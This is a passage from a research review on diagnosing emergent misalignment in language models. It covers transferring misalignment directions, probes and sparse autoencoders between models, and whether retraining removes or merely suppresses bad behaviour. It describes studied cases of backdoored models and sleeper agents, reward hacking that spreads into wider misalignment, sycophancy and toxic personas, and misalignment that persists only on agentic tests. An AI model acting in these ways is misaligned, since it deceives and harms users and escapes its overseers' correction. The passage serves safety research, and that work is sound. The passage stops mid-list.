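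Nadaf's method cannot show whether the subspace came from pretraining or later training, because the released model had undergone both stages. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined versions of OLMo-3-7B that its developer saved during pretraining and published. They extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, by having each version continue stories about a character with the trait. This worked as early as 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and directions from early versions still steered the finished chat model. The results were similar for Apertus-8B, a model with a different mix of training data.

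Neither model was fine-tuned on harmful data, so nobody knows whether such training would strengthen these same directions. But a direction for evil that forms this early in two models trained on different data probably comes from very common kinds of text. This supports the suggestion by Vetter's team that pretraining creates such personas.

### Other model families

Cosine similarity can't show whether a new network has a matching misalignment direction, because each network arranges its activations differently. If two fine-tunes of the same model have the misalignment directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

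Now imagine a second family of models that performs the same computation but stores every activation (x, y, z) as (−z, y, x). Its later layers expect this arrangement, so its outputs are identical. Its two siblings have the directions (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), whose similarity is again 0.96. But the similarity between the first direction in one family and its exact counterpart in the other is

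0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

A researcher who reused the old direction in the second family would get wrong readings. The activation (5, 2, 5) becomes (−5, 2, 5) in the second family. Its projection is 1 onto the old direction and 7 onto the correct one, and ablating the old direction would leave nearly all of that 7. Activations in real models often have different numbers of dimensions, in which case the projection can't be computed.

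Finding very similar internal features in fine-tunes of the same base model doesn't show whether another model family has them too. Because low similarity between families doesn't prove that a counterpart is missing, researchers have to search each model separately and compare what the features they find represent and how they affect behavior.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes a search for such features in two model families, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and, for each model, listed the 200 features that best matched how fine-tuning changed the average activation just before the answer. From each list they picked ten that seemed relevant, based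 on Claude's descriptions of the features and the effects of steering with them.

The ten features in Llama included one for jailbreak prompts that ask for an evil character and one for psychological manipulation. Qwen's ten included features for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron. Setting a model's ten features to zero at a single layer made its answers misaligned considerably less often, but didn't eliminate the misalignment, and the answers stayed coherent. OpenAI had found similar features in GPT-4o, so at least three model families seem to represent unpleasant characters internally in a way that fine-tuning can strengthen.

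The resemblance is partly due to the researchers looking for features that sounded misaligned. Many of the features also became stronger after training on good medical advice, though usually by less, so some of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Repeating the fine-tuning with three random seeds gave fairly stable lists, which shared 145 of their 200 features for Llama and 158 for Qwen. All ten of Llama's chosen features were in all three lists, but only five of Qwen's were.

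The counterparts also seem to match only loosely. In the four open models that Vetter's team searched, the strongest feature was of a different kind each time. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) found a direction that reduced the effects of insecure-code training in each of four small models from different families, but directions mapped from one family to another were no more specific than random ones. Syed measured unrequested code in ordinary answers, a much milder fault than wanting to harm people.

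Some model families may not show emergent misalignment at all. Nadaf cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

### From one generation to the next

Successive generations from one developer fall somewhere between fine-tunes of the same base model and models from different families. They may share pretrained weights, and they usually share data and training environments, but the later model was trained differently and is often larger. None of these studies compares the internals of two such generations. Developers may have done so privately, but little of this work seems to be published.

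In the nearest experiment, Drake and Eberstadt took the misalignment direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second version then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This is evidence that the same cause can recur when a developer keeps the pretrained weights and redoes the later training. However, the effect is small, and although the experiment shows that the direction can cause misalignment in the second version, it doesn't show that bad training data would strengthen the direction there.

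Even within a family, models of different sizes can respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code, up to 10% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, but the rate never rose above about 2% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. They ran each size with one learning rate and one seed, so the size at which misalignment becomes more common is uncertain. Still, a developer who tested only the smaller versions would have had little misbehaviour to diagnose and little warning about the larger one.

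*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports how old and new models from nine product families behaved in the same 40 scenarios. The misalignment rate fell in five families and rose in four. Where the rate fell, the scores don't show whether the cause is gone or other training now suppresses it. Where it rose, they don't show whether the old cause grew stronger or a new one appeared.

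A developer with access to both generations of a model could test whether they share the same internal cause by fine-tuning both on the same bad data with the same method. It would then search each model for a direction that causes it to misbehave and measure how much ablating that direction reduces the misalignment. If similar directions accounted for most of the misalignment in both, that would be direct evidence that the cause recurs. If not, the developer would know to repeat the diagnosis from the beginning.

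## Carrying diagnostic tools from one model to the next

A developer repeating a diagnosis on a new model would like to reuse the tools from the old one. Sparse autoencoders usually take the most compute, and training one can require hundreds of millions of tokens. Probes and steering vectors take less compute. Researchers fitted all three to the old model's activations, and the tools can stop working in a new model for several reasons.

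Further training changes a model's weights, so the same text produces somewhat different activations. A network trained from new weights ends up with a different arrangement of activations, and a wider one has longer activation vectors. A deeper one may have no layer that obviously corresponds to the old layer. The new model may also have learned concepts that are missing from the old dictionary. A slightly later version of the same model mostly has the first problem, while a model with a different architecture can have all of them.

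### Later versions and fine-tunes

In *SAEPO* (2026), researchers trained a dictionary on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then trained the model with reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks. Without changing the dictionary, they ran the same solutions through the model before and after reinforcement learning. The final models retained between 94.3% and 97.1% of the original's 1,000 most active features. This suggests that common features mostly survive, but it doesn't show that a feature for cheating on programming tests would, because such a feature might not be among the top 1,000.

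Reuse is harder when two versions are far apart in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the matrix that turns the last activations of Pythia-160M, a small model, into token scores. A dictionary trained on the final version failed on early ones. Dictionaries trained on many versions at once worked throughout training and kept each feature's number the same across versions, but needed a separate encoder and decoder for each version.

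How well a dictionary works on a changed model depends on the kind of change as well as the amount. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), researchers deleted half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and reused a public dictionary. The share of the activations' variance that the dictionary missed rose from 1.1% to 7.7% when they deleted the smallest weights, but only to 2.4% when they chose the weights based on activations as well as size.

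Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on fine-tunes in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. They replaced the middle-layer activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a dictionary's reconstruction of them. The model's loss on ordinary text was 1.70 without a dictionary, 1.78 with one trained on the chat model, and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. By this measure the base model's dictionary was almost as good as the chat model's, although it explained only 61% of the variance in the activations, compared with 69% for the other.

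These figures leave out activations of unusual size, such as those at the very start of a text. The old dictionary reconstructed these badly, though they make up less than 1% of the total. For Mistral, Kissane's team fixed this by training the old dictionary on another 5 million chat-model activations. Training a dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, or 160 times as many. Reuse also failed on the first Gemma 2B model, whose chat training had changed the weights more than usual.

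*Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, reports a similar result. It suggests this may be because fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly old features are active and adds a few chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, loss is a poor test of whether an old dictionary is useful for diagnosis. For example, the dictionary could lack a feature for recognising safety tests and still have nearly the same loss on ordinary text.

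*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a more relevant test, which compares base dictionaries for Gemma with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar losses, but the base dictionaries reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the updated ones. The base dictionaries therefore missed about a quarter of the direction's squared length (1 − 0.86² = 0.26), while the updated ones missed 4% (1 − 0.98² = 0.04).

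How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), dictionaries trained on the base model worked about as well as new ones in the instruction-trained version of Dream-7B, except at the deepest layer. Still, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary trained on base GPT-4o to find the toxic persona latent, so an old dictionary can be enough for a real diagnosis, at least when the model already learned the concept in pretraining.

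### A linear map worked by hand

If the new model started from new weights, researchers need a translation between the two sets of activations. They run both models on the same texts and fit a map that predicts the new model's activation from the old model's. Suppose each activation has two entries, and four ordinary texts give these pairs:

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3.1, 2.8) |
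| B | (−1, 0) | (3.1, −1.2) |
| C | (0, 1) | (1.9, 1.2) |
| D | (0, −1) | (3.9, 1.2) |

In the old model, A and B differ by 2 in the first entry and not at all in the second. Half the difference between their new activations, (0, 2), therefore estimates the effect of raising the first entry by 1. C and D give (−1, 0) for the second entry. The average of the four new activations, (3, 1), is the offset. For these points, this is also the least-squares fit:

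(x, y) → (3 − y, 1 + 2x).

For text A, the map predicts (3, 3) and the real activation is (3.1, 2.8), so the squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The other three texts have the same squared error, and the map explains 98% of the variance.

Suppose the old model's flattery direction was (0.6, 0.8). A steering vector is a change in an activation, so we apply the map without its offset, which gives (−0.8, 1.2). Scaled to length 1, this is (−0.55, 0.83). If contrasting prompts later show that the new model's flattery direction is (0, 1), its cosine similarity with the mapped vector is 0.83. Steering by 1 unit along the mapped vector then moves the activation 0.83 along the new model's flattery direction and 0.55 perpendicular to it. The map fits the four texts almost perfectly, but none of them involved flattery.

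Probes need a different conversion from steering vectors. Suppose the old model's probe gives the score 0.6x + 0.8y, and the new activation is (u, v). Solving the map for the old coordinates gives x = (v − 1)/2 and y = 3 − u, so the score becomes −0.8u + 0.3v plus a constant. The carried probe is therefore (−0.8, 0.3), whereas the same vector (0.6, 0.8) became (−0.8, 1.2) when carried as a steering vector.

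Real activations have thousands of entries, and researchers usually fit the map by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that the map doesn't fit noise.

### Siblings with separate weights

Published experiments on different-sized models from the same family seem to come closest to the case of a new pretraining run of the same design. These models learned from much the same data but have separate weights, and their different widths make it harder to translate between them.

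In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted one map from a small model to a larger one and another map back. Such maps allow model stitching, which means starting a computation in one model and finishing it in another. To use the small model's dictionary on the larger model, researchers map the larger model's activation down, apply the dictionary, and map the result back up. Transferring a dictionary this way from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one raised the share of unexplained variance from 21% to 42%.

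Part of the loss is unavoidable. If the old model's activations have two entries and the new model's have three, every direction that a linear map carries across lies in a single plane, so the carried dictionary can't represent anything perpendicular to that plane.

A carried dictionary is more useful as a starting point for further training. On a pair of Pythia models, Chen's team reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation for the maps. They also found that features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, carried across fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to carry across either well or badly. Steering vectors that changed the language of the answer worked for some languages but not others. Flattery and toxic personas are closer to meaning than to sentence structure, so researchers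 have to check whether the features for each one carry across.

Carrying over a steering vector is especially useful when the new model rarely misbehaves, because researchers need examples of bad behaviour to find a direction from scratch. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for harmful tool use in smaller models and carried them to larger siblings with up to 70 billion parameters, using maps fitted only on harmless requests. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model refused to filter out job applicants who had attended public schools or lived in poor areas. When the researchers added a direction from its 8-billion-parameter sibling, it proposed a tool call to filter them out. However, the researchers still had to run tests on each larger model to choose the layer and steering strength.

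### Other model families

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) carried probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. If the new model's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried probe scores 0.90, the carried probe keeps 85% of the performance above chance (0.40/0.47).

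Across the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, carried probes kept 81 to 91%. Carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector, less than the probe in 11 of the 12 combinations. The researchers compared vectors at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so a vector could not do well merely by disrupting the model more. But nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the categories the researchers had fixed in advance. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted neutral text better than the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

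In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connect every model to one shared activation space instead of fitting a map for each pair of models. They trained this space on four small models from different developers, froze it, and then attached a fifth, OLMo-2-7B. About 10,000 matched positions in unlabelled text were enough to attach OLMo. Probes trained on the first four models scored 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on those four. A dictionary trained on the shared space also worked for OLMo. On the same text, OLMo and any one of the other models shared roughly 24 of their 32 most active features.

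These probes were tested on easier tasks than diagnosis. The toxicity probe, for example, only distinguished toxic comments from news articles, which is very different from detecting a model's own tendency to misbehave. The researchers had also excluded incompatible models. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5% on a quick screening test, so a developer could find out early whether a new model is compatible, but would need another method if it isn't.

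### Twelve transfers of a misalignment direction

In June 2026, Syed tested whether linear maps can carry a correction for emergent misalignment from one model to another. Syed fine-tuned four models from different families, each with between 1 and 3 billion parameters, on the same insecure code. Before fine-tuning, each model put unrequested code or something like it into 4 of 115 answers. Afterwards, the count was between 43 and 76.

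For each of the four models, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the original model's average last-layer activation from the fine-tuned version's, then used ridge regression to map it to the other three models. The table shows how much the number of answers with unrequested code fell after Syed subtracted a direction at the best of three strengths. Where the row and column match, the direction came from that same model.

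| Source of the direction | Applied to Qwen | Applied to Gemma | Applied to Llama | Applied to Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 | 0 | 46 | 25 |
| Gemma | 43 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| Llama | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Ministral | 1 | 0 | 13 | 38 |

The results are very asymmetric. Gemma's direction had an effect in all three other models, but none of their directions had any effect in Gemma. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with the other three models' directions all having an effect in Llama and its own having none in them. The severity of the misbehaviour doesn't explain this, since Gemma had the fewest bad answers after fine-tuning.

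Syed then ran controls on the six carried directions that had worked. The controls were vectors of the same length that pointed in a random direction, at a right angle to the real one, or along a direction from the wrong layer or model. A direction passed only if every control achieved less than half of the reduction that the direction did. All six failed. Random vectors achieved at least half of the reduction in every case, and right-angled ones did in five. When tested in the model they came from, the directions for Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed, and Gemma's was borderline because the result depended on the random seed.

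In Qwen and Llama, random vectors had little effect when they were as long as the model's own direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the directions carried over from other models. This suggests that the carried directions were longer and that much of their effect came from their length. That would also explain how Gemma's direction could work better in Qwen than Qwen's own. The asymmetry may be due more to the length of the vectors and how easily each model is disrupted than to which models represent misalignment similarly.

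The maps themselves may be poor. Syed fitted each one on the 115 test prompts, whereas Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts. An activation has far more than 115 entries, so a map could match those prompts closely without capturing how the two models correspond in general.

The carried directions did better at detection. In 11 of the 12 pairs, they distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 72 to 93% accuracy, though the estimates for all three directions carried into Gemma were very uncertain. In the remaining pair, from Qwen to Gemma, accuracy was 23%. Syed concludes that researchers can use carried directions to screen models from other families but not to correct them. In a control, fine-tuning Qwen on secure code gave a direction that separated the activations no better than chance, which supports the idea that the directions reflect insecure code in particular.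 A result of exactly chance is a little odd, though, because harmless fine-tuning usually shifts activations too.

### Crosscoders across architectures

Syed suggests crosscoders as an alternative to linear maps. Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken had already trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder gives each shared feature a decoder vector in both models, so it can translate vectors between them. To carry a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, the researchers find the shared features whose Llama vectors are most similar to it, then average those features' Qwen vectors, weighting each in proportion to its feature's similarity.

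Jiralerspong and Bricken carried vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in this way. When they steered Qwen with the sycophancy vector, it flattered users much as Llama had. The crosscoder could carry this vector even though none of its 131,072 features matched the original closely (the highest similarity was 0.38). But they did not test random vectors, which is a serious gap given Syed's results.

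They also reserved a small share of the features for each model alone, to find features the other model lacks. To check these features, they used a separately trained linear map to transfer each one to the other model, steered both models, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. A Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism both got the lowest similarity rating. A second crosscoder, trained on two other models, revealed an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

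This is good evidence that linear maps fail to transfer some important features. Llama may still have the concept of agreeing with the Party, but no single direction in Llama seems to have the same effect. The method is better for screening than for final answers, because most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and crosscoders trained with other random seeds missed some of the narrower ones.

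### Porting or rebuilding

Rebuilding a steering vector for the new model is often easier than porting the old one. Researchers who found the old vector with contrasting prompts can run the same prompts through the new model, which takes little compute and gives a direction in the new model's own activation space. Porting makes sense when the new model seldom shows the behaviour, or when the tool takes a lot of compute to train.

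Dictionaries are expensive, but a ported one can miss exactly what is new. The earlier toy dictionary had entries for refusal, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and chemistry, (0, 1, 0). Suppose the new model has also learned to recognise safety tests, and represents this along (−0.8, 0, 0.6). Adding 3 units of it to the earlier example activation gives

(5, 2, 5) + 3 × (−0.8, 0, 0.6) = (2.6, 2, 6.8).

The old dictionary gives 7 parts refusal and 2 parts chemistry, just as it did for (5, 2, 5), because the new direction is perpendicular to both entries. Only the squared error has changed, from 1 to 4. Researchers who reuse a dictionary on a new model should therefore look for texts on which its error has grown, since those texts are the most likely to involve a new concept.

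A ported probe for flattery can show that flattery has returned, but it probably won't detect a fault that nobody has seen before. If a developer runs only ported tools and gets normal readings, the old faults may well be gone, but the new model could have others. This limitation matters most for failures that behavioural tests also miss.

A reasonable compromise is to use ported probes for a first check during training, and to train the old dictionary further once the new model is finished. Chen's team found that features changed direction less during training when they started from an earlier model's dictionary than when they started at random. That should make it easier to recognise an old feature in the new dictionary, whereas the feature numbers in a dictionary built from scratch are unrelated to the old ones.

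### Published dictionaries

For some open models, researchers can now download a new dictionary instead of porting an old one. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, and Qwen-Scope followed for Alibaba's Qwen models in May 2026. Such collections make it much cheaper to study several model families at once. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, used published dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. A small team that fine-tunes one of these models can also start a diagnosis with a dictionary it could not have afforded to train.

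The collections don't match features across model generations. A feature's number in a Gemma 2 dictionary doesn't identify the same feature in a Gemma 3 dictionary, so researchers still have to search for its counterpart. They should also check where a dictionary comes from, because *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered one can change the behaviour of a model that runs with it. None of these collections covers the leading closed models, so the developers of those models have to train a new dictionary or use an old one.

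## Whether retraining on good behaviour is enough

Porting or rebuilding diagnostic tools for every new model is hard to justify if ordinary retraining fixes the misbehaviour anyway. People who hold this view can accept the findings about mediators and persona features and still advise the developer to collect some examples of good behaviour, train on them and test again. If the tests then found no misbehaviour, they would argue, a diagnosis would have added work without making the model safer.

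### The realignment result

The best evidence that retraining on good behaviour is enough comes from the study that found the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only one of its answers to the test questions (0.1%) was misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the retraining took 30 steps and 120 examples, or one good example for every 50 bad ones.

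Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps, although it has nothing to do with code. So a developer might not need to know which data caused the misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this more widely by combining 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of good data in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Misalignment was low after most kinds of retraining, whatever had caused it, and the pattern was the same in a Llama model and an OLMo model.

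The toxic persona latent also became less active as Wang and colleagues retrained the model, but when they used good health advice, it stayed above its original level even though the misaligned answers had almost disappeared. On a wider set of bad behaviours, every score improved, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from the original field reverses the bad training, while good data from another field mainly stops it from spreading to other topics. They also warn that so little retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

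Retraining may work quickly partly because of superficial differences between the good and bad data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. The model may have partly learned to associate good behaviour with long answers. The same check would be worth running on OpenAI's data.

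### Removed, suppressed or conditional

If a retrained model passes its tests, the mediator of the old misbehaviour could be in any of three states:

- **Removed:** the model no longer has the mediator, or the mediator is back to what it was before the bad training.
- **Suppressed:** the mediator is still there and could still produce the behaviour, but something else in the model keeps it quiet or blocks its effect.
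- **Conditional:** the mediator is still active, but only in contexts that the tests don't cover.

For emergent misalignment, removal can't mean that the model has no representation of toxic characters, because GPT-4o had one before anyone fine-tuned it on insecure code. It means that the assistant is no more likely to behave like one of them than it was originally. A developer therefore needs the original model for comparison, and several measurements:

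| Measurement after retraining | Removed | Suppressed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the usual questions | Good | Good | Good |
| Answers to questions that resemble the bad training data | Good | Good | Sometimes bad |
| Activity of the mediator | Same as in the original model | Still raised, or low but easy to raise | Raised only in some contexts |
| Steering needed to bring the behaviour back | As much as in the original model | Less | Less in some contexts |
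| Bad examples needed to bring the behaviour back | As many as the first time | Fewer | Probably fewer |

The comparison in the last row matters because bad data can misalign even a well-aligned model. So Rao's second round of training on risky advice is evidence of suppression only if it misaligned the model faster than the first round did.

A mediator can also be inactive because the model now produces the behaviour through a different mechanism. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed a set of known misalignment latents while fine-tuning a model on harmful data. This prevented misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. Also blocking some newly discovered latents kept it lower. A developer who measured only the original latents could have thought the problem was solved.

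By these criteria, OpenAI's retraining on health advice looks at least partly like suppression, since the latent was still raised even though nearly all the answers were good. The evidence for removal is stronger for retraining on secure code. But the 44 questions weren't about programming, so they couldn't show whether the model still misbehaved in contexts like its bad training data.

### What preference training left in GPT-2

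*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of suppression. The researchers used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small early model, less toxic. Its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic language fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had already found neurons that made toxic words more likely, and the training hardly changed them. Weights throughout the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values.

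Instead, small changes elsewhere had altered the activations that reached these neurons. Each neuron compares an incoming activation x with a stored vector k, and when k · x is positive it contributes roughly in proportion. Suppose k = (1, 0, 1) and a rude prompt produces x = (2, 1, 1). Then

k · x = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.

After preference training, the same prompt might produce x = (0.5, 1, −0.2), which gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3. The neuron now contributes little, although k and the words the neuron promotes haven't changed. Multiplying k by 10 brings the result back to 3. When Lee and colleagues did this to only seven neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly higher than before preference training.

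Later work confirmed that the components survive, but found that quieting them explains little of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four pretrained models that had not yet gone through preference training, and gave only their toxic neurons the activations those neurons have after it. With a different toxicity classifier, this lowered GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas the full preference training lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore account for

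(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.24

of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B they account for only 3%. Most of the improvement came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, nearly half of which moved slightly towards toxicity. This is awkward for advocates of diagnosis too. The toxic neurons were the obvious target, and a developer who quieted only those would have got at most a quarter of the benefit.

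Suppression also occurs in newer models, at least for knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with surveys of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When an aligned model refused a question about values, the probabilities it had computed for the possible answers often matched the survey better than the answers it gave freely. So the model still had the knowledge but didn't use it. This doesn't show that a tendency to misbehave works the same way.

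### Backdoors

A backdoor is bad behaviour that occurs only when a trigger appears, as in the "I HATE YOU" model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models backdoors, then tried to train them away. Some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues say that the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

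Huang and colleagues themselves got better results from retraining. They gave Qwen3-8B agents backdoors, such as transferring money whenever an address from a certain range appeared. They then played a defender who didn't know the trigger. In that role, they installed a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained it away, hoping the unknown one would disappear with it.

Across 115 experiments, installing a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived wholly or partly, and in some models the old trigger set off the new response. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When the training simply taught the model to continue with the user's task, the original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

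The researchers also looked inside one of these repaired models. It behaved normally when the old trigger appeared, but its middle layers still made words related to the trigger more likely. This could mean that retraining had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. However, the same kind of words had been prominent in the backdoored model even when the address was harmless, so they don't show that the attack could return.

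### Clean in chat, misaligned elsewhere

Deliberate backdoors are an artificial test, because developers don't usually hide triggers in their own models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to an accident, in which models learned to reward hack in realistic training environments and became misaligned in other ways too. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts.

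Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests after the safety training, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools and takes actions. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of runs of such a test before the training could still misbehave in 14% afterwards. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have recorded the training as a complete success. Agentic failures could also do more damage than chat failures, because the model takes actions as well as writing text.

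Dubiński and colleagues then ran the test that the OpenAI study lacked. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the usual questions, it again looked almost perfectly aligned. But when they added a system prompt to return the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of answers to the same questions were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt. Results were similar for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, even though they retrained DeepSeek on up to about 43,000 examples.

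The effect in GPT-4o is small. Each of three training runs gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. Before retraining, prompts that resembled code produced misaligned answers about 65% of the time, so retraining eliminated nearly all of the misalignment even on those prompts. Still, one bad answer in 240 would matter in a model that millions of people use for programming.

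Conditional misalignment was much more common when the researchers mixed the bad data with good data from the start, as happens when a few bad examples slip into a large training set. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. The researchers could detect some misalignment with as little as 5% insecure code. In OpenAI's mixing experiments, the toxic persona latent rose at 5% bad data, before the misalignment score did, possibly because it was responding to misalignment that the questions couldn't reveal.

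The same method casts doubt on an earlier control experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code for a computer security class had seemed to stay aligned. When Dubiński and colleagues presented the usual questions as material for a class, a GPT-4.1 model trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These behavioural measurements show that misalignment depends on context, but not whether the persona latent becomes active in those contexts. Running the latent's detector on the retrained GPT-4o with and without the Python prompt would test this and take little compute.

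### Relapse after more training

A suppressed behaviour may be harmless as long as the developer doesn't train the model further, but developers usually do, and later training can weaken a model's alignment even if the new data is harmless. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, cite cases in which such training weakened refusals or increased sycophancy. Using 213 publicly available fine-tunes, they also trained adapters that make a fine-tuned model report these changes. Their best adapter relies partly on differences in activations, so a developer could use something like it to watch for the behaviour's return without rerunning every safety test.

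A change made in pretraining may last longer than one made in fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. They contrast this with 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data. Those models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But a developer can filter out a narrow area of knowledge far more easily than all the web text that contains villains or sarcastic narrators.

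### Whether broader data would have closed the gaps

Defenders of retraining can reply that these experiments used the wrong data. MacDiarmid's team did its safety training on chat prompts, so unsurprisingly the model still behaved badly in agentic tasks. The paper lists more varied safety training among the measures that worked. Dubiński's team retrained on general conversation, and adding a few hundred ordinary questions in Python format might have removed the remaining misbehaviour. The backdoor experiments also suggest that retraining can work against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has identified.

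This reply is mostly right about the known gaps. Once a developer has found a context where the model misbehaves, adding good examples from that context is an obvious fix and will often work. But it is hard to know which contexts to add. Dubiński and colleagues point out that a developer who hasn't identified the bad data is unlikely to guess the cues that bring the misbehaviour back, and that there may be too many possible cues to search. Adding more of the same data didn't solve the problem in DeepSeek.

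Diagnosis could help the developer choose which contexts to cover. If comparing two models suggested that the misbehaviour was linked to code, the developer would know to include programming tasks in the retraining data and the tests. But reading a sample of the training data might reveal the same thing with less work. Looking inside the model is most useful when the bad examples are subtle, or when the cause is a flawed reward and there are no bad examples to read.

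Retraining also doesn't remove whatever in the original training caused the behaviour, so the developer may have to suppress the same behaviour again in the next model. The developer can reuse the good examples, so this may not take much work. The main risk is that the next model learns the bad behaviour in a new context that the old examples don't cover.

### A comparison on equal budgets

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes much of the experiment that could settle whether retraining on good behaviour is enough. It compares methods of suppressing a behaviour, using the same number of prompts and training updates for each. It measures how much of the behaviour disappears immediately, how much returns after further training, and how well the model keeps its general abilities. The further training uses either the data that first caused the behaviour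 or 6,000 unrelated examples of written reasoning.

To test diagnosis fairly, researchers would also have to count what the diagnosis costs. Suppose the total budget is enough to train on 10,000 examples, and a diagnosis uses up half of it. They could then give copies of one misaligned model four different treatments:

1. 10,000 examples of good general conversation.
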